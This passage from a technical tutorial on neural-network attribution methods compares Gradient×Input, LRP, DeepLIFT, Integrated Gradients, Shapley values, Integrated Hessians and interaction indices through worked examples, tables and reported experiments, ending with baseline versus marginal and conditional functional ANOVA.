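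LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor also give inputs a share of terms in which they do not occur. An input in $N^+$ receives part of every term that involves only inputs in $N^-$. Deng and colleagues criticise this for interaction terms, but the sum in their theorem also includes terms with a single input. If we replace the ReLU in the example above with the identity function, the unit becomes additive, with main effects of 4, 1 and −3 and no interactions. Deep Taylor still returns 1.6, 0.4 and 0, because it divides the third input's negative main effect between the other two.

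Grad-CAM is a related case that stops at an internal layer. A convolutional layer in an image network produces a stack of maps, where $A^k_p$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at location $p$. Grad-CAM scores each location by

$$a_p = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p\Bigr),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to map $k$, averaged over all locations. The result is a coarse heat map of locations and does not extend to single pixels. If the rest of the network uses only the average of each map, the gradient is the same at every location. Before the final ReLU, the scores then equal Gradient×Input applied to the layer's activations and summed over the maps.

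The table below lists the weights that Deng and colleagues derive for all fourteen methods. Three of these methods have not come up yet. Occlusion-patch removes a block of pixels and gives the whole drop in output to each pixel in it. Prediction Difference averages Occlusion-1 over several baselines, and Expected Gradients does the same with IG. In the table, $\kappa_G$ is the sum of the powers in input $i$'s own sign group, $z_G$ is the group's total contribution, and $\gamma$ stands for $\alpha$ in the positive group and $\beta$ in the negative one.

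| Method | Independent terms of $i$ | Interaction terms with $i$ | Terms without $i$ | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | first-order term of a linear stand-in | 0 | 0 | whole model |
| LRP-ε, ReLU only | first-order term of a linear stand-in | 0 | 0 | whole model |
| Grad-CAM, before final ReLU | first-order term of a linear stand-in | 0 | 0 | model after one internal layer |
| Occlusion-1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | whole model |
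| Occlusion-patch | 1 | 1 | 1 if the term involves another pixel in the patch | whole model |
| Prediction Difference | 1 | 1 | 0 | whole model, averaged over baselines |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | $\kappa_i/\lvert\kappa\rvert$ | 0 | whole model |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | $\kappa_i/\lvert\kappa\rvert$ | 0 | whole model, averaged over baselines |
| Shapley value | 1 | $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | 0 | whole model |
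| DeepLIFT Rescale | 1 | $\kappa_i/\lvert\kappa\rvert$ | 0 | **one layer** |
| Deep SHAP | 1 | $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | 0 | **one layer** |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | 1 | $\kappa_i/\kappa_G$, halved if the term involves both groups | 0 | **one layer** |
| LRP-αβ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma\,\kappa_i/\kappa_G$ | $\gamma\,z_i/z_G$ if the term lies in the other group | **one layer** |
| Deep Taylor | $\gamma$, with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ | $\gamma\,\kappa_i/\kappa_G$ | $\gamma\,z_i/z_G$ if the term lies in the other group | **one layer** |

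The Gradient×Input entry follows the linear stand-in model. Expanding $F$ itself around the baseline gives the weight $\kappa_i$ instead, as derived earlier. The LRP-αβ and Deep Taylor entries require the unit's output to be zero when all its inputs are zero. Otherwise, the change $\Delta y$, which the proof divides, differs from the whole output $y$, which LRP divides.

The last column matters most for comparing methods. IG and Rescale have identical weights, but the powers $\kappa_i$ apply to the model's features in IG and to the previous layer's activations in Rescale. Deng and colleagues left the layer-by-layer methods out of their numerical tests for this reason.

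### The same function computed in two steps

For $F = x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, IG on the whole function gives the scores $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. Suppose instead that a network computes the function in two layers, first $h = x_1^2$ and then $F = h\,x_2$, and we apply the IG weights to each layer separately.

In the last layer, $h$ and $x_2$ both have power 1, so each receives $\tfrac12$. In the layer before it, $h$ depends only on $x_1$, so its whole share goes back to $x_1$. The final scores are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which still add up to 1. The higher power of $x_1$ does not affect them because the last layer contains only $h$ to the first power.

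DeepLIFT Rescale gives the same result if the network builds the product from squaring units:

$$h\,x_2 = \tfrac14\bigl[(h + x_2)^2 - (h - x_2)^2\bigr].$$

The unit for $(h+x_2)^2$ has the value 4 and passes 2 each to $h$ and $x_2$. The unit for $(h-x_2)^2$ is zero at both the input and the baseline and passes back nothing. Multiplying by $\tfrac14$ leaves $\tfrac12$ for each variable.

The two calculations differ because they follow different paths. IG on the whole function moves $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, so both equal $t$ and $h = t^2$. Layer-by-layer IG moves $h$ and $x_2$ together in the last layer, so $h = t$ there instead. The average slope of the product with respect to $x_2$ is the average of $h$, which is $\tfrac13$ in the first calculation and $\tfrac12$ in the second.

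A network could also compute $h = x_1x_2$ first and then multiply by $x_1$. The last layer gives $\tfrac12$ to $x_1$ directly and $\tfrac12$ to $h$, which splits its share equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Order of computation | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2x_2$ in one step | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| $x_1^2$, then times $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1x_2$, then times $x_1$ | 3/4 | 1/4 |

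Equal division in each layer, as in Deep SHAP, does not remove the problem. It gives the Shapley value, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, for the first two orders of computation but $(\tfrac34, \tfrac14)$ for the third. In the running example, a network that computes $x_1^2$ first changes the scores from IG's $\tfrac{29}{6}$ and $\tfrac76$ to $\tfrac92$ and $\tfrac32$, which happen to be the Shapley values even though every layer used IG weights.

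### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input, however they compute it. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give such networks identical scores. IG, Gradient×Input and the Shapley value satisfy it because they depend only on the function's values or derivatives. Layer-by-layer IG, Rescale and Deep SHAP violate it, as the example above shows.

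We can pass gradients back layer by layer because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever intermediate steps we choose. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, LRP and DeepLIFT replace derivatives with ratios of finite changes, for which the chain rule fails in general. But the formula they give to show this describes a single chain of quantities, where the ratios cancel and the rule holds. The rule fails when a unit has several inputs, because the method must then divide the unit's change among them, and the result depends on which quantities the network combines first.

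The argument for the axiom is that training can produce different parameters for the same function, depending on how it starts, and these differences should not change the explanation. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) also warns that without the axiom, scores may reflect unimportant details of the network's structure.

The effect can be large. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested LRP's $z^+$ rule, which passes scores only to inputs with positive contributions, on the image network VGG19. The test images contained regions with no connection to the output being explained. The researchers then added neurons that responded to those regions but whose effects cancelled out in the next layer, so the network's outputs stayed the same. Nearly all the attribution moved to the disconnected regions.

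Suppose a unit has one real contribution of 1, and we add two artificial contributions of +99 and −99. The unit's output does not change, but the $z^+$ rule now passes only 1% of the score to the real input and 99% to the artificial positive one. LRP-ε would pass back +99 and −99, which cancel when they reach the same pixels.

The axiom is still arguably too strict for someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output, since two networks that compute $x_1^2x_2$ in different orders have different internal steps. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) points out that layer-by-layer methods also score the neurons in between, without extra computation. These scores are useful for studying the network's parts, but they do not make the feature scores a property of the function $F$, which is what the Taylor account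 describes.

Some of these scores leave out a lot even as descriptions of the network. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) examined eight methods with modified propagation rules, including Deep Taylor, LRP and DeepLIFT, and found that the explanations from all of them except DeepLIFT were independent of the parameters in later layers. The scores from such a method cannot reflect an interaction that arises in those layers, whatever weights the method uses within a single layer. The finding should not extend to LRP-ε in a ReLU network, though, because its scores there equal Gradient×Input and the gradient depends on the weights of every layer.

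### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues rewrote LRP-ε and Rescale as gradients with one change. Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the weights and the activation slopes along each path from a feature to the output, then adds up the paths. LRP-ε and Rescale do the same, but replace the slope $\sigma'(z)$ at each activation with a ratio:

$$\text{LRP-ε: } \frac{\sigma(z)}{z}, \qquad\qquad \text{Rescale: } \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}.$$

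The score is the result multiplied by $x_i$ for LRP-ε, or by $x_i - b_i$ for Rescale, so one can implement either method in a few lines of code by overriding the gradient of the activation function.

For a ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z$ equals the slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. LRP-ε therefore equals Gradient×Input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, if $\epsilon$ is negligible. With a sigmoid, the ratio and the slope can be very different. The sigmoid is about $\tfrac12$ near $z = 0$, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about $\tfrac14$. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to produce meaningful scores with such activations.

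The ratio in Rescale is the average slope of the activation between its baseline and input values. So Rescale multiplies average slopes, whereas IG averages the product of the slopes along the line. The two results are equal if only one slope on each path varies, as in a network with a single layer of activations followed by a weighted sum. With more layers, they can differ, as in the earlier example $x_1^2x_2$.

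| Condition | Methods with equal scores |
|---|---|
| Linear model, zero baseline | Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Rescale, IG |
| ReLUs only | Gradient×Input, LRP-ε |
| No biases, $\sigma(0) = 0$, zero baseline | LRP-ε, Rescale |
| ReLUs only, no biases, zero baseline | Gradient×Input, LRP-ε, Rescale, IG |
| One layer of activations, then a weighted sum | Rescale, IG |

IG matches the other methods in the fourth row because halving the input of a ReLU network without biases halves the value of every unit. The same units stay active between the baseline and the input, so the gradient is constant along the line.

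It is easy to leave out one of these conditions. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) credits Ancona and colleagues with showing that Rescale equals Gradient×Input and LRP whenever the baseline is zero and $\sigma(0) = 0$ for the activation function. But a single tanh unit with input 1 meets both conditions, and Rescale gives the input a score of $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$ while Gradient×Input gives it 0.42. Biases can also make the methods disagree. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ outputs 2 at $x = 12$. Rescale gives $x$ a score of 2, but Gradient×Input and LRP-ε give it 12, since neither counts the bias of −10 as part of the feature's effect.

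In 2017 experiments with image and text models, Ancona and colleagues found that Rescale usually approximated IG well and ran faster. The exception was a recurrent text network whose gates multiply activations together. Their version of Rescale leaves the gradient of such products unmodified, so it overcounts as Gradient×Input does. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(2,1)$ with a zero baseline, the output is 1 and IG splits it into $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac14$, but their Rescale gives each feature a score of 1.

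## Can gradients score interactions as well as single features?

Every method so far returns one number per feature, so the effect of an interaction is included in the scores of the features involved. *Explaining Explanations* proposes scoring pairs of features separately. A feature's IG score is a function of the input, and if that function is differentiable, we can apply IG to it. The paper calls the result Integrated Hessians (IH), after the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that the method uses.

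### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

Write $\mathrm{IG}_i(F)$ for the function that gives feature $i$'s IG score at each input. Then

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \mathrm{IG}_j\bigl(\mathrm{IG}_i(F)\bigr)$$

is the part of feature $i$'s score that IG in turn attributes to feature $j$. For two different features, writing out both integrals gives

$$\Gamma_{ij}(x) = (x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(b+\alpha\beta(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

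The factor $\beta$ comes from the outer integral, which runs over inputs a fraction $\beta$ of the way from $b$ to $x$. At such an input, feature $i$'s distance from the baseline is $\beta(x_i-b_i)$. The factor $\alpha$ comes from the chain rule. The inner integral evaluates $F$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $b$ to that input, so a change in that input's feature $j$ moves the evaluation point only $\alpha$ times as far.

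For $i=j$, the product rule adds a term with a first derivative, because the IG score contains $x_i-b_i$ as a factor:

$$\Gamma_{ii}(x) = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha\,d\beta + (x_i-b_i)^2\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i^2}\,d\alpha\,d\beta,$$

with both derivatives again taken at $b+\alpha\beta(x-b)$.

If the second derivatives are continuous, $\Gamma_{ij}=\Gamma_{ji}$. *Explaining Explanations* reports these two terms separately, while Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add them to get a pair score of $2\Gamma_{ij}$. The pair scores below use the sum.

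Because IG is complete at both steps, the numbers $\Gamma_{ij}$ for a fixed $i$ add up to feature $i$'s IG score, and all of them add up to $F(x)-F(b)$. The diagonal number $\Gamma_{ii}$ is feature $i$'s IG score minus its half of every pair score. *Explaining Explanations* interprets $\Gamma_{ii}$ as the feature's main effect.

On a Taylor term, IG multiplies by $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$ and leaves the powers unchanged, so the second application simply multiplies by $\kappa_j/|\kappa|$. The shares of the term are therefore

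$$\text{feature } i:\ \frac{\kappa_i^2}{|\kappa|^2}, \qquad\qquad \text{pair } \{i,j\}:\ \frac{2\kappa_i\kappa_j}{|\kappa|^2}.$$

They add up to 1, since they are the terms of $(\kappa_1+\cdots+\kappa_n)^2$ divided by $|\kappa|^2$.

For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the pair receives $\tfrac12$ and each feature receives $\tfrac14$. But $x_1x_2$ is a pure interaction, so both main effects should be zero.

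### How a pure interaction leaks into main effects

The double integral depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through their product $u=\alpha\beta$, so we can reduce it to a single integral along the line from baseline to input:

$$2\Gamma_{ij}(x) = 2(x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1 u\,(-\ln u)\,\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\bigl(b+u(x-b)\bigr)\,du.$$

The weight $u(-\ln u)$ integrates to $\tfrac14$, so with two features and a constant mixed derivative, the pair's score is exactly half its synergy. The other half goes to the main effects through the first-derivative term in $\Gamma_{ii}$. For $x_1x_2$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ at the point $(u,u)$ is $u$. This slope is nonzero only because $x_2$ is already partly present, but the formula counts it towards $x_1$ alone.

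Fumagalli and colleagues give a general formula for partial interaction effects in which a pair keeps its own synergy with a weight of 1 and also receives shares of larger synergies. IH does not fit this formula, because its weight for a Taylor term with only two features is $2\kappa_1\kappa_2/(\kappa_1+\kappa_2)^2$, which is at most $\tfrac12$.

The loss grows as the powers become more unequal. In the earlier example with powers 100 and 1, the pair receives less than 2% of the output and $x_1$ receives 98% as a main effect, although $x_1$ alone has no effect.

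In the running example at $(1,1)$, the shares work out as follows:

| | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IH share of $3x_1$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| IH share of $x_1x_2$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| IH share of $2x_1^2x_2$ | 8/9 | 2/9 | 8/9 |
| IH total | 149/36 ≈ 4.14 | 17/36 ≈ 0.47 | 25/18 ≈ 1.39 |
| Synergy | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Adding half of the pair's score to each main effect gives $\tfrac{29}{6}$ and $\tfrac76$, the IG scores. But the pair's score is less than half of its synergy, and $x_2$ gets a main effect it should not have.

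Since the fraction lost differs from term to term, the pair's score can have the wrong sign. For $F = 1.05\,x_1^2x_2 - x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, the synergy is $0.05$, while IH gives the pair $1.05\cdot\tfrac49-\tfrac12\approx-0.03$.

IH can still reveal interactions that attributions hide. *Explaining Explanations* uses a network that computes an exclusive or (XOR), whose output is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. With a zero baseline, IG gives both features zero at $(0,0)$ and also at $(1,1)$, so it does not distinguish an input where nothing happens from one where two effects cancel. IH also gives zeros at $(0,0)$, but at $(1,1)$ it gives main effects of $5.48$ each and a pair score of $-10.96$. A simple polynomial for XOR, $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, helps interpret these scores. Its effects at $(1,1)$ are $1$, $1$ and $-2$, whereas IH gives $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$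 and $-1$, which have the right signs but half the size.

Taking second derivatives only at the input, as the plain gradient method does with first derivatives, would not help here. The XOR network's output is flat around all four combinations of feature values, so its second derivatives there are zero.

The leak comes from applying a method to its own output, not from using gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also describe a Recursive Shapley method, which applies the Shapley value twice and divides $x_1x_2$ the same way, giving $\tfrac14$ to each feature and $\tfrac12$ to the pair.

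They also extend IH to larger sets by applying IG $k$ times. A set $T$ then receives a share equal to the probability that $k$ draws with replacement, each choosing feature $i$ with probability $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$, produce exactly the features in $T$. For $x_1x_2$, two draws pick the same feature half of the time, so half of the term goes to single features instead of the pair. With three draws the pair's share rises to $\tfrac34$, but for any finite $k$ single features still receive some of the term, because every draw may pick the same feature.

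### Two repairs

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn treat the leak as a violation of an axiom that adapts their baseline test to methods that score sets of up to $k$ features. Under this axiom, a method may not assign any part of a synergy among at most $k$ features to a smaller subset of those features. They propose two gradient-based methods that satisfy the axiom.

Augmented IH takes the synergies of up to $k$ features out of $F$ first and gives each one whole to its own set. It then applies ordinary IH to the rest:

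$$\mathrm{IH}^*_T(F) = f_T + \mathrm{IH}_T\Bigl(F - \sum_{|S|\le k} f_S\Bigr).$$

In the running example with $k=2$, nothing is left after the first step, so the scores are the synergies 3, 0 and 3. Gradients matter only for synergies of more than $k$ features.

For $k=2$, this is less work than it looks. By linearity, a pair's score is its synergy, plus its ordinary IH score, minus the IH score it would get with all other features at baseline:

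$$\mathrm{IH}^*_{\{i,j\}}(F)(x) = f_{\{i,j\}}(x) + \mathrm{IH}_{\{i,j\}}(F)(x) - \mathrm{IH}_{\{i,j\}}(F)(x_{\{i,j\}}).$$

So we need four outputs of the model and two integrals of the mixed derivative, however many features there are.

The repair is only partial, since a synergy of three features still leaks into main effects when $k=2$. Sum of Powers, the other method, prevents this too. It gives a Taylor term with more than $k$ features only to sets of exactly $k$ features, in two steps. IG first divides the term among its features according to their powers. Each feature's share then goes in equal parts to all the sets of size $k$ within the term that contain it. If the term has $s$ features, there are $\binom{s-1}{k-1}$ such sets, so a set $T$ of size $k$ receives

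$$\frac{1}{\binom{s-1}{k-1}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i\in T}\kappa_i}{|\kappa|}$$

of the term. Terms with at most $k$ features go whole to their own set, as in augmented IH.

This method is much harder to compute for a model without a readable formula. For $k=2$, it takes the IG score of one feature in the pair and computes the other feature's Shapley value for that score, then repeats this with the roles reversed. An exact calculation uses the IG score of each feature in the pair at $2^{n-1}$ combinations of present and absent features.

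### One interaction of three features

The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap match the synergies when they score sets of every size. When they score only sets of up to $k$ features, they need a rule for handling synergies among more than $k$ features. The term $x_1^2x_2x_3$, evaluated at $(1,1,1)$ with a zero baseline, shows how they differ from the gradient-based methods when only single features and pairs receive scores ($k=2$). The term equals 1 at this point and would be 0 if any of the three features were absent.

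IH uses the weights $\tfrac24$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$. The pairs 12, 13 and 23 receive $\tfrac14$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac18$, which leaves $\tfrac38$ for the single features. Augmented IH gives the same result because the term has more than two features. In Sum of Powers, $x_1$ contributes $\tfrac14$ to each of its two pairs, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ contribute $\tfrac18$ to each of theirs. Pairs 12 and 13 therefore each get $\tfrac14+\tfrac18=\tfrac38$, and pair 23 gets $\tfrac14$.

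The Shapley-Taylor index divides each synergy of more than $k$ features equally among its subsets of size $k$. When $k=2$, each pair in a three-feature synergy therefore receives $\tfrac13$ of it, whatever the powers of the features.

Faith-Shap chooses its scores by a weighted least-squares fit. For every set $T$, the scores of the subsets of $T$ should add up to as close to $F(x_T)$ as possible, and they must match it exactly when no features or all features are present. By symmetry, every single feature gets the same score $a$ and every pair the same score $p$, and the exact match with all features present requires $3a+3p=1$. The scores add up to $a$ with one feature present and $2a+p$ with two. The model's output is zero in both cases, so these sums are the errors. With three features in total, the method weights the errors equally, and minimising $a^2+(2a+p)^2$ gives $a=-\tfrac16$ and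 $p=\tfrac12$.

| Method, with $k=2$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 13 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IH and augmented IH | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each row adds up to 1, but none shows what the function does, because the only true effect belongs to the set of three features, which these methods don't score at this order. Faith-Shap's main effects are negative because it fits a three-way interaction with lower-order terms, not because any feature lowers the output.

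Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest that methods like Shapley-Taylor and Sum of Powers, which assign interactions among more than $k$ features to sets of size $k$, may suit a search for strong interactions of that size. The recursive methods may be better for emphasising interactions of all sizes up to $k$.

Splitting each set's Shapley-Taylor score equally among its members gives the Shapley value. *Explaining Explanations* states that the two have no such relationship, and counts it in IH's favour that IH scores add up to the IG scores. To see the relationship, consider a synergy of $s$ features with $s>k$. Each feature belongs to a fraction $k/s$ of the sets of size $k$ within the synergy, so the equal split gives it $\tfrac1k\cdot\tfrac ks=\tfrac1s$ of the synergy, which is its share in the Shapley value.

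The two repairs, however, lose the link to IG. For $x_1^2x_2x_3$, splitting each Sum of Powers score equally among its features gives $x_1$ a total of $\tfrac38$, which is neither its IG share of $\tfrac12$ nor its Shapley share of $\tfrac13$. When Augmented IH scores are split equally, terms with at most $k$ features follow the Shapley value and terms with more features follow IG.

### Recovering a model that has only pairs

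A fairer test uses a function whose true effects each involve few enough features for the index to report. A generalized additive model of order $k$ is a sum of functions that each depend on at most $k$ features. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) shows that several Shapley-based indices recover such a model's component functions if the largest sets they score have at least $k$ features. The result covers the Shapley-Taylor index, Faith-Shap and the paper's own $n$-Shapley Values, a family that ranges from the Shapley value to a full decomposition of the function.

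For a fixed baseline, if no synergy has more than $k$ features, the Shapley-Taylor index returns every synergy unchanged because there is nothing to redistribute. Faith-Shap also returns them unchanged, because the synergies fit all outputs exactly.

The component functions depend on how one removes features, as in functional ANOVA. Bordt and von Luxburg require only that the output with the features in $S$ present depends on those features alone, and that it equals $F(x)$ when all features are present. Setting absent features to a baseline meets both requirements and yields the synergies.

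IH fails this test on $x_1x_2$, a model of order 2. It gives $x_1$ a main effect of $\tfrac14x_1x_2$, which depends on $x_2$ and so cannot be a component function of $x_1$ alone in any decomposition. IH does recover purely additive models, because it assigns each single-feature term entirely to that feature. Augmented IH and Sum of Powers recover models of order $k$, because both assign each synergy of up to $k$ features entirely to that set of features.

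How much recovery matters depends on whether real models have only low-order interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg examined a random forest that predicts income from census data and found that it relied on interactions among many features. For such a model, no pairwise index recovers the component functions, and pairwise scores always include a share of the higher-order effects.

### Experiments with Integrated Hessians

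*Explaining Explanations* (2021) experimentally compared IH with other interaction methods. ReLU networks have zero second derivatives away from their kinks, so the researchers replaced each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, when computing the explanations. This required no retraining.

They first measured how long it took to score all feature pairs for 1,000 inputs with 5, 50 or 500 features, using a five-layer network with 128 units per layer. For 500 features, even a sampled estimate of the Shapley interaction index, which is related to the indices above, would have taken about 1,000 hours, so they did not complete it. With many features, IH was also faster than several simpler methods, because standard software computes second derivatives in parallel. IH approximately satisfied completeness with fewer than 300 points in the integral, and often with about 50.

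The accuracy test used simulated data with known interactions. Each input had ten independent, normally distributed features, and the label was a weighted sum of 20 interactions between randomly chosen pairs. In each version of the test, all the interactions had the same form, which was $x_ix_j$, $\tanh(x_i+x_j)$, $\cos(x_i+x_j)$, or the maximum or minimum of the two features. A three-layer network predicted the labels with a correlation above 0.99. Each method ranked the pairs for every input, and the researchers multiplied the highest-ranked interactions in the label by random noise and retrained the network. A better ranking should make the error rise faster.

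IH did better than all the simpler methods on all five types, and about as well as the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley-Taylor index. The simpler methods included second derivatives at the input and ArchDetect, which compares outputs with features switched on and off.

However, the benchmark tests only the ranking of the pairs, not the size of their scores. For the labels made of products, a network that has learned the function has constant mixed derivatives, so IH gives every pair exactly half its synergy, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The benchmark therefore supports using IH to find strong pairs but cannot detect the leak into main effects.

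The researchers also applied IH to sentiment models trained on film reviews. For the sentence "this movie was not bad", a fine-tuned DistilBERT predicted positive sentiment with 98.2% confidence, while a convolutional network trained from scratch predicted negative sentiment with 97.6% confidence. The IH interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive in DistilBERT. In the convolutional network, most interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". Over the whole validation set, DistilBERT was about 91% accurate and the convolutional network about 82%.

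Another sentence described a movie as "bad", "terrible", "awful" and "horrible". The four adjectives had positive interactions, although each is negative. The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning that a further insult adds less once a review has called a film terrible. This is plausible, but the examples are single sentences, and nothing outside the model confirms what the scores mean.

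They did have outside evidence in a study of leukaemia drugs. The data contained 12,362 measurements of how a patient's cancer cells responded to a pair of drugs, each described by 1,235 features. IG ranked the presence of the drug Venetoclax as the most important feature, but its score varied widely between samples. IH attributed part of this variation to a strong negative interaction with Artemisinin, and additional data supported that interaction ($p = 2.31\times10^{-4}$). The interaction also tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in a group of cancer-related genes.

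Another test on the simulated products compared four choices of baseline. Averaging IH over many baselines identified the interactions better than using any single baseline, and drawing the baselines from the training data worked best. The formula helps explain why a poor single baseline does badly. For a term $c\,x_ix_j$, the pair's score is $\tfrac c2(x_i-b_i)(x_j-b_j)$. One of the four choices sets each baseline value to the feature's minimum in the training data. The score is then large when both features are far above their minimums, even if $x_ix_j$ is close to zero. Averaging the score over independent baseline values with mean zero gives $\tfrac c2x_ix_j$, which is proportional to the interaction in the label.

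## What changes when the baseline is replaced by the data distribution?

In the tests of Integrated Hessians, averaging over baselines drawn from the training data worked better than any single baseline. Averaging also changes what the scores measure. We now treat an absent feature as unknown and average the output over the values it could have, instead of setting it to one fixed value.

### Two ways to average

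Let $X$ be a random input drawn from the data. Marginal fANOVA keeps the features in $S$ at their input values and draws the others from their joint distribution, whatever the values in $S$ are:

$$F_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_S, X_{-S})\bigr].$$

Conditional fANOVA draws the other features only from cases that match the input on $S$:

$$F_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[F(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The recursion for the effects stays the same, but the constant $f_\emptyset$ is now the average output instead of the output at the baseline.

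Fumagalli and colleagues prove when the baseline, marginal and conditional effects agree. If the features are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest, so the conditional and marginal effects are the same. If the model is linear, the marginal effects equal the baseline effects with $b$ at the mean of the data, even for dependent features. With $b$ at the mean, all three agree if the features are independent and the model is multilinear, meaning that no feature has a power above 1 in any term. The average of a product of independent features is the product of their averages, so averaging over the absent features gives the same output as setting them to their means.

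A single squared term is enough to make the baseline and marginal effects differ. One test function in the same paper is $2x_1 + x_2^2 + x_3^3$, with normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x_2 = 1$, the baseline effect of $x_2$ is $1 - 0 = 1$ for a zero baseline, but the marginal effect is $1 - \mathbb{E}[X_2^2] = 0$ because the average value of the square is 1.

### The running example with normal features

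In the running example, $F = 3x_1 + x_1x_2 + 2x_1^2x_2$, suppose that both features are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. If we know only $x_1$, then $x_2$ averages to zero and leaves $3x_1$. If we know only $x_2$, the first two terms average to zero, but $X_1^2$ has an average of 1, so $2x_2$ remains. The pair gets the rest:

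$$f_{\{1\}} = 3x_1, \qquad f_{\{2\}} = 2x_2, \qquad f_{\{1,2\}} = x_1x_2 + 2(x_1^2 - 1)x_2.$$

| Effect at $(1,1)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline fANOVA, $b = (0,0)$ | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Marginal fANOVA, standard normal features | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The mean of the data is $(0,0)$, the same point as the baseline, so the two rows differ only because of the square. We can write

$$x_1^2x_2 = (x_1^2 - 1)\,x_2 + x_2.$$

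The first part averages to zero over either feature, so it belongs to the pair. The second part depends only on $x_2$, so it belongs to the main effect of $x_2$. A single Taylor term can thus contribute to several marginal effects, whereas in the baseline version each term belongs to exactly one set of features. With standard normal features, a term contributes to its own set and to every set obtained by removing features with even powers. For example, $x_1^2x_2^2$ contributes to the constant, both main effects and the pair.

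Both answers for $x_2$ are reasonable. Changing $x_2$ has no effect on the output when $x_1$ is fixed at 0, but raising $x_2$ by 1 raises the output by 2 on average when $x_1$ varies as it does in the data.

### Correlated features

The marginal and conditional versions differ when the features are dependent. Suppose the model is $F = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$, and the two features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The marginal effect of $x_2$ is zero, but its conditional effect is $\rho x_2$, because that is the expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2$. Since the effects must add up to $x_1$, the conditional version also assigns the pair an interaction of $-\rho x_2$, even though the model has only one term.

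This doesn't contradict the result of Kuo and colleagues that no decomposition in their scheme can create an interaction in an additive model, because their scheme requires that the order of removing features doesn't matter. With dependent features, conditional averaging doesn't meet this requirement. Averaging over $x_1$ given $x_2$ and then over $x_2$ given $x_1$ leaves a function of $x_1$, while the opposite order leaves a function of $x_2$.

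Marginal averaging avoids this problem but combines feature values that never occur together. Apley (2016) illustrates this in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* with 200 points scattered closely around the line $x_2 = x_1$. The marginal average at $x_1 = 0.3$ uses the model's output over the whole range of $x_2$, although the data there contain only values of $x_2$ near 0.3. A flexible model such as a regression tree or neural network can output almost anything in the regions without data.

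Whether to use marginal or conditional effects depends on the question. Marginal effects describe how the model's output responds when we change its inputs, even if the resulting inputs may never occur in practice, while conditional effects describe what we can infer about the output from a feature's value, including through its relationship with other features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that the two kinds of importance measure often differ drastically when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings.

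There is some freedom even within the marginal approach. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, also measure interactions by replacing inputs, or parts of a network, with samples from a distribution. They hope that a new interaction could reveal when a deployed model behaves differently than it did under supervision. For the product $x_1x_2$ their interaction is

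$$(x_1 - \mu_1)(x_2 - \mu_2) - \sigma_{12},$$

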